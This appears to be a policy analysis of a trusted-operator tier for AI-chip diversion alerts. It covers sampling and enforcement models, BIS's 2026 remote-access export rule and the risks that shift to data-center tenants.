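|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | None |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About threefold |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Tenfold |

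The 100,000-chip fleet from the earlier example produces 36,500 false alerts a year. If investigators opened a tenth of them, they would need more than eight years to collect 30,000 clean checks. By then the operator might have new owners, different staff and several generations of newer chips. One year of clean checks at that rate would support a discount of about three and a half.

This method is cautious because it assumes the worst rate that the checks leave plausible. It also ignores everything else the agency knows, such as whether an operator has good guards, suitable owners and a long record of accurate inventories. These should all reduce diversion, but without data, an agency can't say whether they reduce it by a factor of two or of 50.

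Pooling results from ten similar operators would collect evidence ten times as fast. But the average could hide one bad operator among nine good ones, so pooled results are better evidence about the vetting standard than about any particular company.

An audit that misses violations can also do harm. In a laboratory experiment on taxes, Kasper and Alm, in *Audits, Audit Effectiveness, and Post-audit Tax Compliance*, found that people complied more after an audit that detected most of their undeclared income, and less after one that detected little. An operator may likewise comply less after an audit fails to notice that its chips are missing.

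### Why fewer checks make an operator look safer

An agency can't replace this sampling by comparing how many violations it has found in each group. Investigators will find about a fifth as many violations among operators they check a fifth as often, even if both groups offend at the same rate.

Suppose ordinary and vetted operators each produce 10,000 alerts, and 100 in each group are real. Investigators open half of the ordinary operators' alerts at random and find 50 diverted chips. They open a tenth of the vetted operators' alerts and find ten. An official comparing these counts might conclude that vetting makes operators five times safer, and cut checks on vetted operators to 2% of alerts. The next year investigators would find only two diverted chips, and vetted operators would appear to have improved again even if 100 of their alerts were still real.

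Gaps of this size are realistic. The Heritage Foundation's *C-TPAT* repeats a claim that CBP was four to six times less likely to examine members' shipments than nonmembers', which is slightly above the ratios GAO recorded.

Dividing violations by checks removes the illusion in this example. Investigators found 50 violations in 5,000 alerts from ordinary operators and ten in 1,000 from vetted operators, so the rate is 1% in both groups. But this works only when investigators pick alerts at random, and in practice they will pick the most suspicious ones first. If they check only the most suspicious alerts from vetted operators but a broader range from ordinary ones, the vetted group could have more violations per check even if it is much safer overall.

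The agency can fix this by checking a fixed minimum share of every operator's alerts at random, whatever its status, and recording these checks separately from the targeted ones. With a 5% minimum, investigators would open 500 random alerts from each group and expect to find five diverted chips in each. They could easily find three in one group and eight in the other by chance, so the agency should wait for several years of results before changing the discount. It should not lower the minimum after a run of clean results, because it would then take longer to gather the evidence it needs to notice a change.

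Random selection doesn't help if investigators accept weaker explanations from companies they trust, as CBP seems to have done with CTPAT members. For the random sample, the agency could remove the operator's name from the file and have a second investigator judge the explanation. This won't always conceal a well-known company's identity, but it takes little extra work.

### Harrington's two inspection groups

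Random checks can also affect how operators behave, if they lose their status after a bad result. The economist Winston Harrington published the standard model of this in 1988 to explain why American companies mostly complied with environmental rules even though inspections were rare and fines were small.

In his model, as *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations* (Friesen, 2001) restates it, the regulator divides companies into two groups. The light group faces few inspections and low fines, and the strict group faces more inspections and higher fines. A company caught breaking the rules in the light group moves to the strict one. A company that passes an inspection in the strict group has some chance of moving back.

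This threat can make a company comply even when complying costs more than the expected fine. In the strict group, a company will comply up to a cost of

*p*₂*F*₂ + *βp*₂*u*(*p*₂*F*₂ − *p*₁*F*₁) / (1 − *β*(1 − *p*₁))

where *p* is the chance of inspection, *F* is the fine, 1 and 2 stand for the light and strict groups, *u* is the chance of returning to the light group after passing an inspection, and *β* is the weight the company gives to the next period relative to the current one.

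*An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) tested the model with inspection rates of 20% and 50%, fines of 50 and 300 experimental dollars, and a *β* of 0.9. The expected fine in the strict group is 150. With a 90% chance of return, the limit is 352.5, so a company in that group with a compliance cost of 200 should comply. With a 10% chance of return, the limit falls to 172.5, and the same company should break the rules.

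The model's weakness is in the light group, where the expected fine is only 10. Regulators would find their worst offenders in this group, even though it holds the companies they trust most. A company with a compliance cost of 200 and a 90% chance of return does best by breaking the rules until it is caught, complying in the strict group until it is moved back, and then breaking the rules again.

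Friesen shows that if the regulator wants full compliance, dividing companies this way has no advantage over keeping them in a single group. The expected fine in the light group must by itself exceed the cost of complying, because a company that always complies pays the same in either group and so has no reason to fear demotion. This is a serious objection to copying the model for chips, where even one large diversion could do lasting harm.

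The objection is weaker if demotion hurts honest companies too. A data center that lost trusted status would have to answer more questions and might lose customers, even if it never broke another rule. Harrington's model leaves out these harms, so it probably understates how well demotion would deter an operator that values its reputation.

### Laboratory and field tests

Cason and Gangadharan's participants were 114 students at Purdue University, who chose over and over whether to comply or violate and earned real money. In the light group, they violated 73% to 93% of the time in the conditions where the model predicted that they always would. In the strict group, they responded to both the cost of complying and the chance of return, though less sharply than predicted:

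| Cost of complying | Violations with a 10% chance of return | Violations with a 90% chance of return |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 22% (model: 0%) | 18% (model: 0%) |
| 200 | 49% (model: 100%) | 37% (model: 0%) |
| 375 | 81% (model: 100%) | 64% (model: 100%) |

A better chance of returning to the light group reduced violations at every cost level. For a trusted-operator tier, this suggests that a demoted operator should be able to regain its status after passing real checks. Cason and Gangadharan attribute the gaps between predicted and actual behavior to mistakes, which people make less often when mistakes are more expensive. Students playing for about $13 are a rough stand-in for a cloud company with lawyers, but the high rate of violations in the light group is hard to dismiss. An earlier experiment by Clark and colleagues, which Cason and Gangadharan use for comparison, also found low compliance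 in that group, at 12%.

Evidence from real companies is more mixed. Cason and Gangadharan cite a study of American pulp and paper mills in which regulators inspected violators more often for three to six months after catching them. Another study, of Canadian petroleum storage sites, found that inspections deterred later violations only slightly. Shimshack and Ward (2005) found that one additional fine for water pollution reduced statewide violations by about two-thirds in the following year, but they detected no effect from non-monetary sanctions. A tier whose main sanction is loss of status may therefore deter few violations, unless losing that status is expensive.

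Good compliance under weak enforcement doesn't prove that Harrington was right either, because it could also result from *regulatory dealing*, in which the regulator tolerates violations in some places in return for better compliance elsewhere. A chip agency might overlook late paperwork from an operator that always lets inspectors in. This could be sensible, but an outsider looking at the figures would struggle to tell it from neglect.

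Friesen proposes two changes to Harrington's design that would suit chip tracking. Companies would move into the strict group at random and leave only after passing an inspection. Her version saves inspections by never checking the light group, which would be unwise for chips. But an agency could keep its minimum level of random checks and also pick a few trusted operators at random each quarter to lose their discount until they pass a chip count. No operator could then be sure of avoiding scrutiny that year, and being picked would carry no stigma.

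The other change is to audit an operator's past. An experiment by Alm and colleagues, also described by Cason and Gangadharan, compared audits that extended into a taxpayer's past with audits that extended into the future. People could evade the forward-looking audits by cheating until they were caught and then behaving for the next two periods. Cason and Gangadharan point out that regulators often can't look backward, because last year's emissions are gone. But a chip that disappeared last year is probably still missing. If the agency keeps a record of each operator's unopened alerts, it can open them all after catching that operator once.

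### When the threat of revocation deters

A company will be deterred, if it cares only about money, when

chance of being caught × (fine + chance of losing status × value of status) > profit from diversion

The large American operator in the earlier example stood to make $10 million and, with its alerts at lower priority, had a 10% chance of a $60 million fine. It is deterred only if the value of its trusted status, multiplied by the chance of losing that status if caught, exceeds $40 million. A status worth $50 million is enough if the agency always revokes it in such cases, but not if the agency does so only half the time.

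Lower alert priority is unlikely to be worth that much on its own. Suppose each alert that investigators open costs the operator an hour of staff time, at $100 an hour. If investigators open a tenth of the 36,500 alerts a year instead of all of them, the operator saves about $3.3 million a year. Losing that saving for three years would cost it about $10 million, a quarter of what is needed.

CTPAT members may not notice the benefit. Bakshi and Gans cite a University of Virginia survey of members in which only 35.4% of the importers who answered the question said that CBP inspected them less often after they joined.

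The agency could make the status more valuable by linking it to faster licensing or larger chip purchases, but a more valuable status is harder to take away. When the US government ended the Korean chipmakers' trusted status in China, it gave them annual licenses to replace most of what they had lost. A status worth $400 million adds only $20 million to the expected penalty if the agency would revoke it one time in 20. A status worth $60 million adds $48 million, which is enough, if the agency would revoke it four times in five.

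Staffing limits the threat in the same way. Fully demoting the 100,000-chip operator would take more than 20 extra investigators. If the agency has only five to spare, the operator can work out that full demotion is unlikely. Small operators would still have reason to worry, because the agency could easily investigate all their alerts. The threat would therefore be weakest against the operators with the most chips.

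Smaller penalties are more believable. Doubling the share of alerts that investigators open, from 10% to 20%, requires another two and a half investigators, and the agency could do it the week after a failed count. It could raise the share to 50% if the operator failed again. But the agency has to impose the penalty reliably, which did not happen with the CTPAT air carrier that had 76 incidents after its reinstatement.

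Mistaken demotions are another reason to let operators earn back their status. Investigators will sometimes blame an honest operator for a chip that a repair depot lost. If each honest operator had a 2% chance of being wrongly demoted every year and could never return, about a third of them would lose their status within 20 years.

The threat of revocation doesn't deter a company that expects to fail before it would feel the loss. In Scholz's *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, cooperation between regulators and companies depends partly on companies valuing future dealings enough to give up short-term gains. The agency should therefore reduce an operator's discount when the operator's finances deteriorate, without waiting for chips to go missing.

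### Alerts that no status should discount

Strong evidence can justify acting on a vetted operator's alert even if diversion is 100 times less likely there than at an ordinary operator. Suppose a chip responds from another country, no shipping or repair record explains it, and this is 10,000 times as likely if the chip was diverted as if the cause is harmless. By Bayes' rule, an ordinary operator's odds of diversion rise from 1:99 to about 101:1, a probability of 99%. A vetted operator's odds rise from 1:9,999 to about even. An investigator should act on either alert at once, because even a 50% chance of diversion is 50 times that of the average alert from an ordinary operator.

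Other alerts deserve full priority for similar reasons:

- A serial number turns up in another company's inventory, a resale listing or a warranty claim.
- An outside record contradicts the operator's explanation, for example when the manufacturer never received a chip that the operator says it sent for repair.
- A cryptographic check indicates that someone has altered the hardware, and no known fault or software update accounts for it.
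- Many chips go silent together while the rest of the network is working and the operator has recorded no maintenance.
- The alert follows a failed count, an undisclosed change of owner or a credible tip, any of which undermines the reason for trusting the operator.

A fixed list like this is cruder than CTPAT's cap on score reductions for its lowest tier, but it is easier to enforce because an overworked investigator can't just assume that a famous company has a good explanation.

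The list must stay short and precise, or harmless alerts will fill it. Location readings can't reliably distinguish Johor Bahru from Singapore, so a data center near that border might produce dozens of top-priority alerts a day if every apparent crossing counted. The rule should cover only readings that place the chip outside its approved country by more than the margin of error. Readings within the margin could go back into the ordinary queue, followed promptly by a second measurement from a closer landmark server.

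## What risks shift to tenants

Some of a trusted operator's tenants rent computing power on its chips, while others keep their own chips in its building. If investigators put off checking the operator's alerts because it is trusted, a tenant may lose chips or service because of a delay it never agreed to.

Some of these risks are inferred, but others are already visible in BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access, which pushes data centers to find out who is using their chips.

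### Renting chips and owning them

| | Tenant rents computing power | Tenant owns chips in the building |
|---|---|---|
| Who bought the chips | Usually the operator | The tenant |
| What vetting the operator covers | The chips' owner and the site | Only the site |
| What it leaves out | What the tenant runs, and for whom | The same, plus the tenant's ownership, purchases and technicians |
| Who loses the hardware in a theft | The operator | The tenant |

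A tier that vetted only operators would leave tenants who own chips unvetted. Operators also have less reason to search for a tenant's missing chips. An operator that loses 500 of its own chips has a strong reason to look for them, whatever priority the agency gives the alert. If a tenant owns them, the operator risks its reputation and perhaps a claim for damages, but not the hardware. An agency should therefore lower the priority of alerts about tenant-owned chips by less, or not at all until it has vetted the tenant too.

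Companies that only host their tenants' servers can be liable under export controls if restricted chips or sanctioned users are in their facilities, even through a tenant's own tenant, according to Mondaq. These companies may have assumed that the controls did not apply to them.

### The remote-access rule

BIS long treated renting out computing power as outside its rules. It took that position in a 2009 advisory opinion and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips could apparently still rent them in Southeast Asia.

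Since 19 November 2026, a supplier has needed a license to send advanced chips to a foreign data center if it knows that the center gives, or will give, restricted-country companies access to more than 12 million TPP. A restricted-country company is one that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Under US export rules, being aware of a high probability that something is true or will happen counts as knowing it.

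A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) uses that figure to convert the threshold into chips:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

A restricted-country company could therefore use up to 757 H100s without crossing the threshold. With Nvidia's newer B200, 334 chips would cross it.

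The threshold depends on how much computing power these companies can use, so an operator with 100,000 H100s could rent 700 of them to a Chinese company and stay below it. But linked data centers, which share resources and workloads over a network, count together. If the same company rented 400 H100s in Johor and 400 at a linked site in Singapore, it would have about 12.7 million TPP. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer finds it unclear whether two separate Chinese customers with 400 chips each would also count together.

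Before and after a sale, the rule works like this:

1. The supplier asks the data center how it checks its customers, including whether anyone from a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls them.
2. If the data center refuses to answer or cannot, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.
3. If the shipment needs no license, the supplier must tell the recipient that providing restricted-country companies with more than 12 million TPP later would require one, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains.
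4. If the data center later crosses the threshold, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer, even though the chips have not moved. The owner, operator or other party making the transfer then needs a license, even if it had no part in the original sale.

Indirect use also counts. If a Singaporean startup rented 1,000 H100s to train a model for a Shanghai retailer, the data center would be providing computing power for a restricted-country company, even though the startup isn't one. Systems that only recommend products or content are exempt if the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS.

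According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), American operators get no general exemption from this control, although they are excluded from the separate license requirement for five higher-risk countries. The rule's text does not cover chips in data centers inside the United States.

BIS also claims that a 2023 rule already covered some rentals. Holland & Knight says BIS considers chips to be "for" a restricted-country company if that company uses more than half of a data center's computing power. A Chinese company renting 400 of a site's 600 H100s would be well below the new threshold but use two-thirds of the site. BIS wants companies that broke the 2023 rule to report themselves, and an operator that did would probably have to name its tenant.

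The legal basis for these restrictions is disputed. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past rentals contestable. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, but the bill did not become law. The firm also says it is unclear whether BIS has the power to impose every part of the new rule. A tenant signing a five-year contract therefore cannot be sure that the current restrictions will last.

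### Disclosure of owners and workloads

Tenants face pressure to disclose more because an operator that wants more chips has to answer its supplier's questions, and to do that it has to question its tenants. BIS had already attached customer checks to some licenses before November, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that existing contracts may not entitle operators to the information they now need, and that tenants may have to change their contracts with their own customers.

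A tenant's answers may reach more parties than it expects. The operator collects them, and the supplier must obtain enough information about the operator's checks to satisfy BIS. A startup could therefore reveal an unannounced investor or customer to companies that also do business with its competitors. This harm is an inference, but the rule does require the information sharing that could cause it.

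An operator can check who owns a tenant and add up the tenant's computing power without looking at its code or data. The operator already knows how many chips each tenant rents, because it bills for them. Finding out who the work is for is harder. Katten advises operators to get statements from customers about their intended uses, including model training. Even a false statement would give the operator some protection, but it would not tell BIS who was using the chips.

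Resellers are particularly hard to check because the operator may never deal with their customers. Mondaq's *Department Of Commerce Seeks Comment On Proposed CIP Requirement* (2024) describes an earlier proposal to make US cloud companies identify their customers, much as banks do. It notes that foreign resellers generally did not track who their own customers were.

A trusted tier could increase or reduce the disclosure of tenants' information. To protect its status, an operator might collect more information from tenants than the rule requires. But if the agency tested the operator's checks on a random sample of tenants, the agency could leave the other tenants' files with the operator.

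### Customers who cost too much to check

Operators may turn tenants away when the new checks would cost more than the profit those tenants bring in. This is an inference from operators' incentives, because public evidence of it is hard to find. Suppose an H100 rents for $2 an hour and the operator keeps 10% as profit. A tenant with one server of eight chips brings in about $140,000 a year, of which $14,000 is profit. If checking the tenant's complicated ownership structure costs $20,000 a year, the operator loses money by accepting the tenant. A tenant with 800 chips and the same structure would bring in $1.4 million in profit, so the check would be worth paying for.

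The small tenant's eight chips are only about 1% of the threshold. But if BIS counts restricted-country customers together, the operator can't safely ignore such tenants, because 95 of them with one server each would exceed the threshold. BIS could make small tenants easier to accept by clarifying whether it counts them together and by allowing a simpler check below a certain number of chips.

Trusted status would give operators another reason to refuse tenants. If one dishonest tenant could make an operator lose the lower alert priority on 100,000 chips, the operator might turn away any company with a Chinese minority investor, even one that the rule does not restrict. Those companies would probably rent from less careful operators, where misuse is harder to detect. To avoid this, the agency should judge operators by the quality of their checks and how quickly they act on signs of trouble,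 not by whether a tenant deceives them.

### Loss of service

A refused license or a blacklisting could interrupt a tenant's work, and existing rules already create that risk. The work would not be interrupted merely because the tenant's data center lost its lower alert priority.

Data centers that were already providing significant computing power to restricted-country companies must obtain a license by 17 February 2027 to continue, or face "future export restrictions". Applying by then is not enough. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) lists as an open question what happens to data centers that apply but do not receive a license in time.

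After a refusal, the restricted-country tenant could lose its service, and other tenants could be harmed too. If BIS stopped exports to the operator, tenants with no connection to China could keep using the installed chips but might get no replacements. If 5% of chips failed each year, a tenant with 500 would have about 475 after a year and could not expand at that site.

BIS can also put a foreign operator on the Entity List without finding that it broke the export rules, even if a tenant's own conduct is good. Mondaq's *BIS Lays Groundwork For More 'High Probability'‑Based Enforcement* (2025) reports that BIS warned that foreign parties could be listed this way for acting against US security interests, for example by training models that could support military intelligence in countries such as China.

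There is some precedent for sparing services that are already running. BIS said its June 2026 guidance on chips for restricted-country companies did not require bona fide data center operators who were otherwise following the rules to stop using or servicing their chips. But this applied only "until further notice", according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). The guidance also came before the November rule, so relying on it now would be risky for a tenant.

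A data center operator can end a tenancy for commercial reasons before the government acts against the tenant. Bridge Data Centres gave Megaspeed's capacity to another customer months before the US government blacklisted the company.

### A tenant's 500 chips fall silent

Late discovery and misplaced blame are inferred risks, most serious for tenants that own their chips. Suppose a Dutch company keeps 500 H100s in a trusted operator's building in Malaysia. One night, thieves remove all 500 with the help of one of the operator's technicians, who files a ticket for a month-long cooling repair.

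An alert that many chips have gone silent at once should normally get full priority, but the ticket appears to explain the silence. The operator's trusted status then allows the alert to wait 30 days.

| | Tenant | Operator's managers | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hour | Its jobs have failed, and nobody had told it about a repair | A ticket says the hall is under repair | 500 chips are silent, and a ticket explains why |
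| Days 1 to 29 | The help desk says the repair is under way | Nothing new, unless someone visits the hall | Nothing new, because the alert is waiting |
| Day 30 | The repair should be over, but the chips are still off | The racks are empty | An investigator asks the operator for evidence |

The tenant has the most useful information from the start. If its contract requires a week's notice of repairs and it received none, the repair ticket is suspicious, which should be enough to restore the alert's full priority. But the agency doesn't know that the tenant received no notice, and the tenant wouldn't know to report this because it is unaware of the alert.

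Suppose a tenant loses 500 chips that it owns and keeps in an operator's data center. At $30,000 each, the chips are worth $15 million. Renting substitutes for 30 days at $2 per chip per hour costs another $720,000. If the contract limits the operator's liability to three months of hosting fees, at $150,000 a month, the operator pays $450,000, and the tenant or its insurer bears the other $15.27 million. If the tenant had rented the chips from the operator instead, it would have lost a month of service, and the operator would have lost the hardware.

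The delay accounts for only part of that loss, since the thieves might have escaped anyway. If an immediate investigation has a 50% chance of recovering the chips and one after 30 days has a 10% chance, the delay costs the tenant $6 million on average and saves the agency and the operator a few hours of work.

The tenant may also have to prove its innocence if chips go missing. The serial numbers trace back to its purchase, while the operator holds the door logs, camera footage and staff records. If the operator investigates first, it has a reason to blame the tenant's technicians. The tenant could also have to clear itself after a false alarm, for example if the operator reported tampering when the tenant had only reinstalled its software.

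An accusation of this kind could be expensive. According to Mondaq, most export-control violations do not require proof of intent. For $15 million of chips, the maximum civil fine could be $30 million. BIS might well decide not to penalize a victim of theft, but the tenant would first have to show that the chips were stolen, using evidence that the operator holds.

### What tenants gain

Tenants also benefit when investigators ask fewer questions. At the false-alert rate in the earlier example, 0.1% of chips a day, the Dutch company's 500 chips would produce about 183 false alerts a year. If nine-tenths of these resolved themselves during the 30-day wait, the company would deal with about 18. If each alert took an hour of staff time at $100 an hour, the company would save about $16,400 a year.

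That saving is small compared with the $6 million the wait would cost in a large theft. The company would save money overall only if it expected such a theft less often than about once in 365 years. A good data center might meet that standard, but an agency would struggle to show that it did with the audit samples it could realistically collect.

Avoiding interruptions could be worth more than the staff time saved. An inspector who shuts down a server to read a serial number could stop a training job running across hundreds of chips, or disrupt several tenants who share the machine. Fewer inspections also mean fewer outsiders near equipment that holds confidential data. A tenant that rents chips gets these benefits without risking any hardware, so it has more reason to welcome a tier than a tenant that owns its chips.

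### Protections in rules and contracts

The November rule gives tenants few protections, and contracts between operators and tenants are rarely public. Much of what is available is law firms' advice on what operators should put in them:

| Protection | What rules or published advice now provide | What a trusted tier could add |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Suppliers warn recipients that a later change of use may need a license | The tenant gets a copy of each alert about its chips |
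| Appeal | Law firms' summaries of the rule mention no appeal for tenants | The tenant can answer the operator's account before the agency accepts it |
| Wind-down | 90 days for existing services to obtain a license | Time for unaffected tenants to move their work |
| Records per tenant | Katten advise tracking computing power by customer group | Chips, alerts and access logs listed by tenant |
| Contract terms | Katten advise giving operators rights to audit, suspend and terminate | Limits on suspension, and compensation for delayed alerts |

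The required notice goes to whoever receives the chips, so a tenant that buys its own might get it, but one that rents might never see it. A copy of each alert would have helped the Dutch company more than any other protection, and software could send it at almost no cost. A tenant that was itself smuggling chips would learn little from the copy, since it would already know the chips were off. If an alert concerned who was using the chips, the agency might need to investigate quietly before the tenant got a copy.

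An appeal should not delay closer scrutiny. If an operator blames a tenant for missing chips, the agency can immediately suspend the lower priority for the operator's alerts and give the tenant ten days to produce its own evidence before deciding who was at fault. The tenant would need access to the relevant door logs and footage, and the operator would have to keep them for longer than an alert can wait for review. If the operator deletes footage after 30 days and an alert waits 30 days, the evidence could be gone when the investigation begins.

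A wind-down period should protect tenants who are not under suspicion. If one tenant is renting chips to a prohibited company, the operator should be able to cut that tenant off immediately while the others keep working. This is easier when the operator keeps separate records for each tenant. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power that serves restricted-country companies from the rest. That would also help contain a shutdown, but it would make it harder to move spare capacity to where customers need it.

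Suspension and termination rights like those Katten recommends help an operator comply, but a tenant could lose access to its chips if the operator wrongly suspects it. A tenant could ask for a clause limiting suspension to the chips or accounts in question, with a refund if the suspicion proves false. It could also ask for a higher liability limit when the operator knew of an alert and failed to pass it on. Large tenants may have the bargaining power to get such terms, but a startup renting eight chips probably doesn't. The agency could protect smaller tenants too by making a minimum set of tenant protections a condition of trusted status.
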